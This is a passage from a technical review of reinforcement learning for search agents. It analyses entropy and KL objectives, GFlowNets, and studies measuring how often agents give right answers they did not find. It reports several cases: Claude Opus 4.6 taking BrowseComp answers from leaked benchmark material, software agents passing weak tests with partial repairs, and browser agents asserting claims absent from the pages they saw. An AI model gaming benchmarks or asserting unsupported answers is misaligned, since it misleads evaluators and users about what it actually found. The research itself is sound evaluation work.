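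Wang and colleagues tried to remove the effect with SignBalance, a method that gives every correct rollout the same advantage, however rare success was in its group. It scales the penalties for wrong rollouts so that the group's advantages still sum to zero. On a model with half a billion parameters, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 71.9% on SAT mathematics, where the answers come from a short list, but fell from 56.6% to 53.6% on MATH-500, where they don't. We would expect this if rare successes are often guesses on SAT mathematics and real solutions on MATH-500.

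The evidence is weaker for search agents. Average exact match over six question sets was 37.8%, compared with 36.0% for Search-R1, but nearly all the gain came from two multi-hop sets. On the other four, the difference was less than 0.4 points. Nobody checked whether the agent guessed less often, so the improvement may have another cause.

### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

A larger search produces an undeserved success most directly when it finds a leaked answer, because the agent doesn't have to judge whether the answer is right. In March 2026, Anthropic revised its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after improving its detection of what it calls unintended solutions. Some of the model's answers had come from benchmark material instead of the research the questions were meant to require.

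The improved check flagged 3 of the 1,266 questions (0.24%) for the single agent and 11 (0.87%) for the multi-agent set-up, in which a coordinating agent hands out the research to others. The second rate is 3.7 times the first, which fits the idea that agents searching in parallel are more likely to run into a leak.

With so few cases, the comparison is weak evidence. If the two set-ups were equally likely to find a leak, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would still occur about 6% of the time. The 3 single-agent cases include only those that an earlier check had missed, so 0.24% isn't the full rate. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a larger budget. The single agent could use up to 10 million tokens in total, while the coordinating agent had a limit of 1 million and passed work to agents with windows of 200,000 tokens each. Anthropic doesn't say how much searching each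 set-up did.

Anthropic then blocked the leaks and reran the 11 multi-agent questions. The agents still got 8 right, so they hadn't needed the leaks for those questions, although they had originally reached those answers illegitimately. They got the other 3 wrong, which lowered the multi-agent score by 0.24 percentage points. The single-agent score fell by the same amount, but Anthropic marked its 3 flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions, so that score may be slightly too low.

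Detected leaks thus explain very little of this model's success. They could matter more in training, where even a rare route earns reward whenever it works, but the revised scores are for a finished model. Those scores also don't account for answers the model guessed or remembered, which a search for leaks wouldn't catch.

Anthropic also varied the budget. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens meaningfully improved Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy. The older Opus 4.5 also benefited, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. If extra tries were enough to produce successes, all three models should have improved. Sonnet 4.5 presumably couldn't make good use of the additional searches or couldn't tell when one had worked. The other two models' gains could still include both supported answers and well-filtered guesses.

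### Four turns against thirty-two

Zhao, Ding and colleagues ran the most direct test of larger budgets in training in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (May 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on 9,000 multi-hop questions with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 search turns, then tested each agent under all four limits. They did this with Search-R1 and with three methods that also give credit to individual steps. GiGPO compares actions taken from similar situations, IGPO rewards searches that raise the model's own estimate of the probability of the right answer, and Tree-GRPO compares branches that start from the same point.

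The table compares agents trained and tested with 4 turns against agents trained and tested with 32. Scores are exact match averaged over five question sets.

| Method | Score, 4 turns | Score, 32 turns | Turns used, limit of 4 | Turns used, limit of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.49% | 43.25% | 1.72 | 5.40 |
| GiGPO | 47.23% | 42.29% | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| IGPO | 49.12% | 44.89% | 3.00 | 2.16 |
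| Tree-GRPO | 44.63% | 44.29% | 2.07 | 2.54 |

Three methods lost 4 to 6 points with the larger budget, and Tree-GRPO barely changed. Raising the limit to 32 turns at test time didn't help the agents trained on 4 turns either. Their scores moved by less than 0.3 points because they still stopped after two or three turns.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses to unstable training. The Search-R1 results support this explanation, because the agent trained and tested with 16 turns scored 37.87%, well below the one with 32. If longer searches steadily lowered scores, the longest budget should have scored worst. A token limit may also have contributed. The paper lists a maximum response length of 4,096 tokens, and if that limit covered the whole rollout, an agent that used all 32 turns would have averaged at most 128 tokens per turn.

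The experiment shows that raising the limit doesn't automatically raise accuracy, through luck or otherwise. But it is a poor test of the chance model, which depends on how many tries an agent makes, because these agents made few. (The paper's text gives averages of about 4 to 8 turns under the 32-turn limit, but its detailed results give 1.4 to 5.4.) For Search-R1, the average rose from 1.7 turns to 5.4. If each turn were a try with a 0.5% chance of a recognised hit, chance success would rise from about 0.9% to 2.7%. A gain that small would not be noticeable alongside a loss of 6 points.

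The questions were also too easy to need long searches. Zhao and colleagues say that agents can almost always answer them within 8 searches, whereas MiroThinker ran a median of 103 queries on BrowseComp. Zhao and colleagues also didn't separate supported answers from lucky ones in this test, so the share of chance successes could have risen even as accuracy fell. Settling the matter would require harder questions, agents that use most of a large budget, and a check of whether evidence supports each right answer.

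## Does an answer gain weight because many routes lead to it?

A larger budget also opens more routes to the same answer. The number of routes wouldn't matter if a trainer maximised only the average reward for final answers, because a perfectly trained agent would always give the answer with the highest reward. But trainers usually add a second term, which can make the number of routes matter. A bonus for varied behaviour gives more weight to an answer with many routes, while under a penalty for departing from the starting model, an answer gains weight only from routes that the starting model was already likely to take.

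### An entropy bonus counts routes

Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. Some trainers add an entropy bonus so that the agent keeps trying different things. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x)] + \alpha H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability of route $\tau$, $x$ is the answer that route reaches, $R(x)$ is the reward for that answer, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

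To find the best $p$, give every route the weight $\exp(R(x)/\alpha)$ and divide by the sum of all the weights, $Z$. Call the resulting distribution $p^*$. Rearranging the objective shows that for any $p$ it equals

$$\alpha \log Z - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The KL divergence in the last term measures how far $p$ is from $p^*$. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so the best choice is $p^*$ itself. Under $p^*$, all routes to one answer are equally likely, because their weight depends only on the answer's reward. If $n(x)$ routes lead to $x$, adding them up gives

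$$p(x) = \sum_{\tau \to x} \frac{\exp(R(x)/\alpha)}{Z} = \frac{n(x)\exp(R(x)/\alpha)}{Z}$$

Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, reaches the same result by working out the value of each intermediate state. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues had pointed out the bias in 2021.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, one answer has a reward of 1 and nine routes, and another has a reward of 2 and one route. Their weights are $9e$, about 24.5, and $e^2$, about 7.4, so the agent gives the worse answer 77% of the time and the better one 23%. These probabilities are optimal under the agent's objective, which gives a bonus of $\ln 9$, about 2.2, for spreading choices evenly over nine routes. The bonus brings the worse answer's total to 3.2, against 2 for the better answer.

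A smaller bonus shrinks the effect. The two answers are equally likely when $\alpha$ is about 0.46, and at 0.2 the worse answer comes up 6% of the time.

A search agent has far more than nine routes, because each wording of a query makes a different route. In the fragrance example, if the agent could word each query in ten ways, there would be 100 versions of the route with the two useful queries and 1,000 versions of the route that adds a useless query about the location of McComb. Both end in the same answer, so the wasteful route would get ten times the total weight. Answering straight from memory has fewer versions than either and would get less weight. The bonus would therefore favour searching here only because a search can vary in more ways.

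### Sharing an answer's weight among its routes

The correction is to give each answer a fixed weight and divide it among the routes that lead there. The shares come from a backward distribution, $P_B(\tau \mid x)$, which starts from the answer and assigns a probability to each route that could have produced it. The target becomes

$$p(\tau) \propto P_B(\tau \mid x)\exp(R(x)/\alpha)$$

The shares for any one answer add up to 1, so summing over its routes gives $p(x) \propto \exp(R(x)/\alpha)$, which no longer depends on $n(x)$. In the example, the weights are now $e$ and $e^2$, so the worse answer comes up 27% of the time and the better one 73%.

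A trainer can apply the correction by adding $\alpha \log P_B(\tau \mid x)$ to the reward. If the nine routes have equal shares, the reward for each falls by 2.2 points, which exactly cancels the bonus for spreading out over them. The single route to the better answer has a share of 1, so its reward stays the same.

*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) proves that the correction works for any backward distribution, so the routes' shares don't have to be equal. A trainer could give one of the nine routes 90% of the answer's weight, and the answer would still come up 27% of the time. In principle, the trainer could use this to favour routes that pass through evidence without changing how often the agent gives each answer. But the theorem doesn't determine which routes deserve larger shares, so the trainer would still need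 some way to judge them.

### Generative flow networks

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to produce each object with probability proportional to that object's reward. It was designed for objects that can be built in several orders, such as molecules. "Reward" in this literature means a positive weight, which corresponds to $\exp(R(x)/\alpha)$ above.

*GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) compares the method to liquid flowing through a network. The liquid enters at the empty object, passes through partly built ones and leaves at the finished ones. The amount flowing into each partly built object must equal the amount flowing out, and the amount leaving at each finished object must equal its reward. To build an object, the model starts at the empty object and chooses each next step with probability proportional to the flow along it.

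Deleu, Nouri and colleagues use an example with two half-built molecules and three finished ones. Each half-built molecule can become either a finished molecule that only it can reach or a third one that both can reach. Say each finished molecule has a weight of 2. With an entropy bonus alone, the shared molecule comes up half the time and the others a quarter each. In a flow network, 6 units enter and 3 pass through each half-built molecule, which sends 2 units to the molecule only it can reach and 1 to the shared one. The shared molecule therefore receives 2 units in total, the same as the others, so all three come up equally often.

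One common training loss, called trajectory balance, checks this condition over a whole route:

$$\left(\log \frac{Z \prod_t P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1})}{w(x)\prod_t P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)}\right)^2$$

$P_F$ is the model's probability of each forward step from one state $s_{t-1}$ to the next, and $P_B$ is the backward probability of the same step. $w(x)$ is the weight of the finished object, and $Z$ is the total flow. If the loss is zero on every route, the model produces each object in proportion to its weight.

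*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) showed that GFlowNets match reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus even when several routes lead to the same object. Researchers had thought the match held only where every object has a single route. If the agent receives $\log P_B$ as a reward at each step and the log of the object's weight at the end, ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus finds the GFlowNet policy. In the paper's experiments, standard algorithms of this kind were competitive with GFlowNet training and sometimes better.

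Deleu and colleagues extended the result to rewards that arrive anywhere along the route. They also showed that trajectory balance is equivalent to an older reinforcement learning algorithm, path consistency learning, run on the corrected reward. So the bias towards answers with many routes comes from leaving the correction out of the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The equivalence assumes a fixed backward distribution, whereas a GFlowNet can learn its own.

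### Many texts, one answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, so only one sequence of tokens leads to a given text. Deleu and colleagues list this among the cases where each object has a single route. Every backward probability is then 1, so the correction has no effect.

*Flow of Spans* (2026) is one exception. It trains a language model that adds spans of varying length instead of single tokens. The model can build the same sentence from different spans, so its training needs a nontrivial backward distribution.

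Whether a search agent has a bias toward answers with many routes depends on what counts as the object. If the object is the whole rollout, it has only one route, so there is no bias to correct. If the object is the final answer, an enormous number of rollouts can end in "McComb, Mississippi", and an entropy bonus counts all of them. A flow method that treats each rollout as a separate object therefore doesn't stop an answer from gaining weight through its many routes. Preventing this would require a backward distribution over all the rollouts that could end in a given answer.

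### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Training for language models more often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before training. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(\tau)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward for the rollout, $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The same rearrangement as before gives the optimum:

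$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\exp(r(\tau)/\beta)$$

Each route now starts with the probability the reference policy gave it, and the reward scales that probability up. Deleu shows that the chance of ending at an answer is proportional to the reference policy's chance of ending there, multiplied by the exponential of the reward. The number of routes no longer matters in itself. If the reference policy takes each of the nine routes 1% of the time and the single route 9% of the time, the two answers start out equally likely. With $\beta$ at 1, training splits the probability between them 27 to 73, the same as the corrected split. The thousand wordings of a three-query search likewise share whatever probability the model gave to searching three times.

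An outcome reward of 0 or 1 multiplies the probability of every correct rollout by the same factor, $\exp(1/\beta)$ divided by a constant, so the proportions among correct routes don't change.

Suppose that on one question, 6% of the starting model's rollouts answer correctly from memory, 2% answer correctly from retrieved evidence, and the other 92% are wrong. The table shows the optimum for three penalty strengths.

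| | Right from memory | Right from evidence | Wrong | Memory's share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 2% | 92% | 75% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 14.3% | 4.8% | 80.9% | 75% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 69.6% | 23.2% | 7.2% | 75% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0.05% | 75% |

With the weakest penalty, the agent is almost always right, and it uses evidence about twelve times as often as before. But three in four of its right answers still come from memory, because the reward doesn't distinguish between the two routes. Removing the penalty doesn't help, because an agent that always searched and one that always remembered would both earn the full reward. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine which of them training produces.

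This indifference among right routes means that the optimum alone can't explain a measured fall in the share of supported answers on a given question. But the average share over many questions can still change. Suppose the starting model answers one question correctly from memory in 40% of rollouts and another from evidence in 1%, and never gets either right by the other route. Memory then accounts for 98% of its right answers. Once training makes the model almost always right on both questions, memory accounts for about half, although the split on each question hasn't changed. With other starting rates, memory's share could rise instead.

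### Why real training can change the split

The formula assumes that the same action always leads to the same state. A fixed document collection can satisfy this, since the same query can return the same passages every time. On the live web, the same query can return different results, so the reward is no longer neutral to the number of routes that lead to an answer.

In a variant of the example, the agent searches in 4% of rollouts, and the decisive page turns up half the time, whatever the agent does. It still starts with 2% of rollouts right from evidence and 6% from memory, but searching now has an expected reward of 0.5, while answering from memory has an expected reward of 1. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the optimum multiplies the chance of searching by $e^{2.5}$ instead of $e^5$, and 97% of the right answers come from memory. Training favours the more reliable route because an agent can learn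 to write better queries but can't control the chance that remains in the search engine's results.

The formula also describes an optimum, and real training may stop well short of it or head somewhere else. Take the simplest form of policy gradient training, with no penalty and one adjustable score for each route. A route's score rises in proportion to how often the agent takes it:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

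Here $\theta_i$ is the score of route $i$, $\pi_i$ is its probability, and $\bar r$ is the average reward. In the original example, the split starts at 75 to 25, so the agent answers from memory three times as often as from evidence, and training raises the score for memory three times as fast. If all wrong rollouts count as a single route, memory's share of right answers reaches about 88% when half of all rollouts succeed, and 95% when nine in ten do. Both routes earn the same reward for a right answer, but the more common one gains share because the agent takes it more often.

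A language model doesn't have a separate score for each route, so those percentages aren't a forecast. Learning from one question also affects its answers to others, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. GRPO's clipping, per-token averaging and small groups make actual training differ further from the formula. With groups of five, 27% of groups at the start would contain at least one right answer from memory, and only 10% would contain at least one from evidence. A strong enough penalty pulls the split back towards 75 to 25, but only if training runs long enough to reach the balance.

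### Flow objectives on language models

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods such as GRPO concentrate on one dominant way of solving a problem and neglect other valid ones. It instead trains the model with a form of trajectory balance. The target is the reference policy multiplied by the exponential of the reward. This has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, so it would also give 75 to 25 in the example above. If FlowRL preserves more variety than GRPO, the reason must be how training approaches the target or how strongly it applies the reward.

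The FlowRL experiments covered mathematics and programming but no search agents. With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.3% for GRPO and 43.3% for PPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 35.6%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO. But at the larger size, PPO beat it on the 2024 AIME problems and GRPO beat it on the 2023 AMC problems.

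Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate how varied each method's solutions to competition problems were. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, which scored second highest. In one example from the paper, the GRPO model applies the same inequality three times and gets stuck. The FlowRL model assumes that two sides of a box are equal, which reduces the problem to a cubic equation it can solve.

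A later study, *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on whether matching the target explains these gains. FlowRL trains a small extra network to estimate the total weight $Z$ for each problem. When Liu, Xu and colleagues replaced that network's output with random noise, average accuracy on the same mathematics benchmarks went from 35.6% to 36.2%. They also tried both versions on an artificial target with three separate peaks, and both produced nearly uniform samples instead of reproducing the peaks. FlowRL's training was also unstable, with enormous gradients in 55 of 421 steps, and it failed to converge on two larger models that activate only part of their network for each token.

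Their own method, GFlowRL, estimates $Z$ by averaging over the group of rollouts that GRPO already collects. It reached 40.9% on the 7-billion-parameter model. It also trained stably on a model with 235 billion parameters, where it scored 83.4% against 82.4% for GRPO. A language model again judged variety, this time on a five-point scale, and gave GRPO 1.21, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93. But Liu, Xu and colleagues caution that their theory only describes the target and doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) offers convergence results for the standard losses, but these wouldn't automatically cover GFlowRL, which adds clipping and other changes.

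One of those changes, dividing a rollout's log-probability by its length, would matter for search agents. FlowRL and GFlowRL both do this to keep long rollouts from dominating the loss. If FlowRL's loss then reached zero, training would have raised a right rollout's probability by a factor whose logarithm is proportional to the rollout's length. Liu, Xu and colleagues consider this distortion mild because solutions to reasoning problems tend to have similar lengths. But an answer from memory can be much shorter than a supported one, so the adjusted target would no longer treat the two alike. It would favour the longer rollout, whether the extra length came from useful evidence or from redundant queries.

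Even an exact flow method would only keep the evidence route at its original 25% of right answers. That is better than letting it fall to 5%, but raising the share requires a different reward or a different starting model. According to the formula, with $\beta$ at 0.2, adding 0.22 to the reward for right answers backed by evidence would make the two routes equally common at the optimum, and adding 0.5 would raise the evidence route's share to 80%.

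## How often do search agents give right answers they did not find?

In the invented example above, three quarters of the model's right answers before training came from memory. Researchers have measured how often real agents answer correctly without finding the answer by taking away the search tools, removing or falsifying the documents, or checking the record of each run for evidence. They have mostly studied finished agents. Their results range from almost never to more than half the time, partly because each team counts something different.

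### Without search tools

*LiveBrowseComp*, published in May 2026, gave six models four attempts at each question with no tools and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. On BrowseComp, scores ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. The average over BrowseComp and three other benchmarks was 38.9%, but that figure is less informative about search because one of the three, Humanity's Last Exam, tests expert knowledge, so a model can legitimately answer its questions without searching.

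Counting the best of four attempts makes memory look more reliable than it is. A model that scores 44.5% this way could be right on as few as 11% of its attempts, if it answered each of those questions correctly only once. The models were also instructed to make their best guess when uncertain, so some of the correct answers may be luck.

If an agent can answer a question correctly without tools, it could also have answered from memory when it had tools, but it may have found the answer in a source instead. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions without tools, and 73.0% in at least one of four attempts with them. These add up to 117.5%, so it must have solved at least 17.5% of the questions both ways. This means that between 24% and 61% of the questions it solved with tools were ones it could also solve without them. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which solved 69.8% with tools, the same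 calculation gives a range from zero to 29%.

The closed-book test can also miss answers that come from memory. A model that can't name a film unaided may recognise the title in an irrelevant search result and answer without any evidence that the film fits the question.

### With the evidence removed

In the second diagnostic in *LiveBrowseComp*, described earlier, models search a fixed library that lacks the documents supporting an answer. The library comes from BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp. Average success over six models, again counting the best of four attempts, fell from 26.1% closed-book (without a search tool) to 6.2% with this search, and all six models did worse.

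This test was designed so that searches could not find the answer, and agents still answered correctly 6.2% of the time. That is much lower than the closed-book rate, which suggests that these agents don't often submit a remembered answer they have failed to confirm. If so, when they use memory to reach a right answer on BrowseComp, they usually recall a candidate and then find a source that supports it.

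However, the comparison is weakened by a difference in instructions. The closed-book prompt included an instruction to guess, while the default search prompt included one to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that remembered the answer but withheld it because it found no source would have followed its instructions and received no credit. Caution may therefore explain some of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2%.

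The third diagnostic traced more than half of every model's queries to the model's own guesses, and that share rose above 60% later in the search. When an agent retrieved a document that supported the answer, it used that evidence within the next three rounds between 24.7% (GLM-5.1) and 32.2% (DeepSeek v3.2) of the time. These rates don't count evidence that an agent used later, and an agent that has already found one good source has little need for a second.

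Counting guesses in queries also overstates the problem, because a guess matters most when it ends up supporting the answer. Sang and colleagues compared two ways of using unsupported prior knowledge to help predict whether an answer was right. On one set of website questions, their full score reached 0.840 (chance is 0.5) when it counted only prior knowledge that fed into the answer, and 0.777 when it counted prior knowledge anywhere in the search.

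### Questions about the last 90 days

Search agents can rarely answer questions about recent facts from memory. One sample question in *LiveBrowseComp* asks for a film about diaspora made by two production companies, one of them named after a budgeting method from the 1970s. The answer is an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026. A model trained before then can't have learned about the release. Closed-book scores on the *LiveBrowseComp* questions were all below 2%, so nearly every success must have depended on information from the search.

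With search, the eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% per attempt on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's summary puts the drop at roughly 25 to 40 points, but the scores it lists give drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging 28.6. DeepSeek v3.2 had the smallest drop, ranking last of the eleven on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions.

The drop may be the part of each BrowseComp score that came from memory, and the paper has some support for this. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem harder to answer by searching. The agents also finished many BrowseComp questions within a few turns, as they would if they were confirming an answer they already suspected, and those quick finishes mostly disappeared on the new questions.

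Memory probably accounts for only part of the drop. If it accounted for all of it, models with higher closed-book scores should have dropped much further. Among the six models with listed closed-book scores, those with higher scores did tend to drop further, but often only slightly. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without tools and Kimi K2.5 only 19.7%, yet their scores fell by 32.4 and 30.1 points. Leaked BrowseComp answers could also help agents on the older questions, and a single search engine may cover recent pages poorly. The scores on the new questions are still useful because they show how well agents search when memory can't supply the answer.

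### When every document is false

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, gave agents false documents. A language model answered each of an agent's queries with one short document, which let the researchers control the document's quality. In the relevant test, every document contained severe factual errors. One calls Claude Debussy a 17th-century Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord. Human annotators checked a sample of the supposedly false documents, and 30 of their 31 judgments agreed that the document was false.

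The study tested twelve systems, including Search-R1 and small GPT-5 models, on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus. The table shows the average outcomes when every document was false.

| Outcome | HotpotQA | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 33.75% | 0.33% |
| Wrong answer | 43.67% | 41.29% |
| Declined to answer | 11.00% | 33.54% |
| Reached the limit of 100 searches | 6.04% | 13.14% |
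| No properly formatted answer | 5.54% | 11.70% |

The agents answered a third of the HotpotQA questions correctly even though every document they received was false. On BrowseComp-Plus, they gave about eight right answers in 2,400 runs. When the documents were irrelevant instead of false, the agents did almost the same, answering 35.02% correctly on HotpotQA and 0.38% on BrowseComp-Plus.

Memory explains most of the contrast. Eleven of the models averaged about 44% on HotpotQA when Rousseau and colleagues tested them without search, but none exceeded 2% on BrowseComp-Plus. Some of the correct HotpotQA answers must be guesses, though, because many of its comparison questions name two candidates or ask for a yes or no, and a guess would often be right. Without searching, the model behind Search-R1 got 72.7% of the comparison questions right, but only 20.5% of the questions that require finding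 one fact before looking for the next.

An agent that answers correctly in this test, despite false documents, may be relying on memory for a good reason. Someone who knows that Debussy lived around 1900 should ignore a page that places him in the 17th century. Rousseau and colleagues accept that such answers may reflect robustness, though they may also mean that the model saw the benchmark in training. An agent that believed everything it read would be more worrying. Search-R1 gave a wrong answer in 89.5% of its runs with false documents and never declined to answer, while GPT-5-mini on its lowest reasoning setting declined in 45% of its runs.

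The two studies disagree about BrowseComp-Plus. Rousseau and colleagues state that models can't answer its questions without supporting documents, and their models almost never did. The models in *LiveBrowseComp* answered between 19.7% and 44.5% of them closed-book. Those models had 230 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with 3 to 8 billion for the open models in the other study. The larger models also had four attempts and were told to guess. The share of a benchmark that an agent can answer from memory therefore depends on the model as well as the questions, and a training set that a small model can't answer without searching may not require a large one to search.

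HotpotQA appears unsafe for either. Even the weakest model in the direct test answered 18.5% of its questions without searching, and Rousseau and colleagues advise against using it to evaluate search agents without a no-search baseline.

### Right answers with weak evidence trails

Sang and colleagues examined 1,350 rollouts in which five agents searched normally, whereas the tests described so far all change what the agent can see. A language model split each final answer into facts, such as names and dates, and looked for a query whose results supplied each fact. If it found none, it attributed the fact to the agent's prior knowledge. On 100 rollouts that people had also linked by hand, the model's links between facts and queries had an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean no missing or spurious links.

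Each rollout then received a three-part score. The score rose when the structure of the evidence suited the question: a chain if one fact leads to the next, or separate direct links if an agent can check the clues independently. It also rose when the agent connected more of the question's requirements to the answer, and fell when the agent relied on unsupported prior knowledge.

The audit described earlier covered 100 rollouts in which this score did not match the correctness of the answer. In 68 of them a wrong answer had a high score, and in the other 32 a right answer had a low one.

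The five agents gave 573 right answers in total, so the 32 cases make up 5.6% of their successes. That percentage isn't an estimate of how often they were lucky, because most of the 32 were wasteful but supported. It may also leave out some lucky answers, since the audit covered only clear disagreements and would have missed an answer from memory with a middling score.

### Lucky passes in software

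Software agents have a similar problem, and there are more data on it. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repair faults in real programs, where tests decide whether a repair is correct. It labelled 122 of 1,136 successful runs (10.7%) as lucky passes, across eight models and 47 tasks. The rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

To compute the score, a program labels each action as exploring the code, editing it, checking the result or general bookkeeping. It then merges several successful runs on the same task into a map of known routes, leaving out the run being scored, and compares that run with the map. A run scores well if it covers what a known route covers and moves steadily from exploring to editing to checking. It loses points for going back and forth or retrying blindly.

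Sahoo and colleagues count a successful run as lucky if it scores below 47 out of 100. They took that cutoff from a pilot study, where a threshold of 46.4 best separated successes from failures, although the pilot used a related score with a different formula. A lucky pass is therefore roughly a successful run with a score more typical of failed runs. Calling a success lucky usually implies that the agent would fail if it tried again, but a low score doesn't show that.

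The paper sorts the 122 runs into five kinds. The last column is an interpretation based on its descriptions.

| Kind of lucky pass | Runs | What the agent did | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Made repeated, disorganised attempts until one worked | Waste, if the agent tested each attempt properly |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Made a partial repair that the tests accepted | Tests that were too weak |
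| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Made a short repair without checking it | Luck or skill |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | Took an unusual approach that works | A valid route missing from the map |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Ran very long without focus | Waste |

The score seems to measure untidy work more than luck. Only the 19 unverified repairs, 1.7% of all successes, look much like guesses, and an expert who spots a simple mistake might also fix it without checking. The 41 partial repairs are a serious problem, but they result from faulty grading. Better tests would reject them however the agent reached them.

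Differences between models may also partly reflect their working habits. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its attempts, with 18.7% of those passes labelled lucky, and it produced a disproportionate share of the minimal, unverified repairs. GPT-4o passed only 34.9%, with 4.1% of those passes labelled lucky. A model that works differently from the others will match the map less well even if its methods are reliable. The map also reflects the habits of the models whose runs it is built from, and models that succeed more often supply more usable runs.

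The full collection could settle much of this, because it has 2,614 runs over 60 tasks and eight models, an average of more than five runs for each combination of model and task. If the lucky passes mostly come from combinations that usually fail, chance is a good explanation, but if they come from combinations that nearly always succeed, the model has a reliable but messy way of doing the task.

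### Agents that operate screens

Some agents use a web browser much as a person does, by clicking, typing and looking at the page. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, tested whether such agents had seen evidence for their answers. In one example, a user asks what the health website WebMD says about burnout, and the agent replies that WebMD recognises it as a real medical condition. The page the agent reached was a list of loosely related search results, including articles on diabetes burnout and parental burnout, and the claim appears nowhere on the screen.

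The benchmark has 220 tasks on live websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each task, people wrote a list of facts that an agent must see to justify an answer. For example, a request for compact furniture for occasional guests requires evidence that the item fits a small room and can serve as a bed. The list doesn't prescribe a product or a sequence of clicks. Two annotators independently wrote lists for 50 tasks, and their lists agreed on 48.

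Nam and colleagues then calculate three success rates, each stricter than the one before:

- Task success requires only that the answer appears to complete the task.
- Evidence success also requires that the agent saw every necessary fact.
- Grounded success also requires that those facts support the main claims in the answer.

The gap between task success and evidence success is the share of tasks on which the agent skipped a necessary check. The gap between evidence success and grounded success is the share on which the agent saw what it needed but claimed more than it had seen. Nam and colleagues report that even strong commercial agents did much worse under the stricter measures, especially when a task depended on an unstated need or on something visual.

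Part of the gap on visual tasks may come from measurement error. A language model writes out what the screenshots contain before judging them. It agreed with human judgments 91% of the time on a sample of 126 runs, but most of the disagreements concerned evidence in visual tasks. The written description can leave out details that support the answer, as it did for one product photo, and this can make a supported answer look unsupported.

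### Why the rates cannot be pooled

An average of these results would be meaningless because the studies count different things and divide by different totals.

| Study and test | What it counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| *LiveBrowseComp*, no tools | Questions a model answers correctly at least once in four attempts without searching | All questions |
| *LiveBrowseComp*, evidence removed | Questions an agent answers correctly at least once in four attempts without a supporting document to find | All questions |
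| Rousseau and colleagues | Right answers when every document is false | All runs |
| Sang and colleagues | Right answers with a poorly structured evidence trail | Audited disagreements |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Repairs that pass the tests after an untidy or unusual process | Successful runs |
| Nam and colleagues | Tasks that look complete but lack evidence | All tasks |

The shares of an agent's right answers that are supported and unsupported depend heavily on its overall accuracy. If an agent gives unsupported right answers to 10% of all questions, these make up half of its right answers when its accuracy is 20%, but only an eighth when its accuracy is 80%.

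The same rollout can also pass under one definition and fail under another. Suppose an agent remembers that Britney Spears was born in McComb, searches for the town and finds a page that confirms it. The question would count towards the closed-book rate, because the model could have answered without searching, but the evidence test for screen agents would count the answer as earned. If the agent had not known the birthplace and had found the page after forty near-duplicate queries, the answer would still pass the evidence test and the question would not count towards the closed-book rate, but the evidence trail could get a low score.

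To know how much reward goes to unsupported answers, a trainer needs the share of right answers that lack retrieved support when the search tools work normally. Sang and colleagues and Nam and colleagues come closest to measuring this. Both looked for that support in ordinary runs, but they studied finished agents rather than the rollouts that earn rewards during training.

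## What does training on final answers alone do to the way agents search?

Training on final answers rewards guesses and remembered answers when they are right. Zhao and colleagues found many training questions on which this probably happened. Their 9,000 multi-hop questions came from collections that list the Wikipedia documents needed for each answer, and their agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many training projects use. That copy lacked the listed evidence for 3,321 of the questions (37%).

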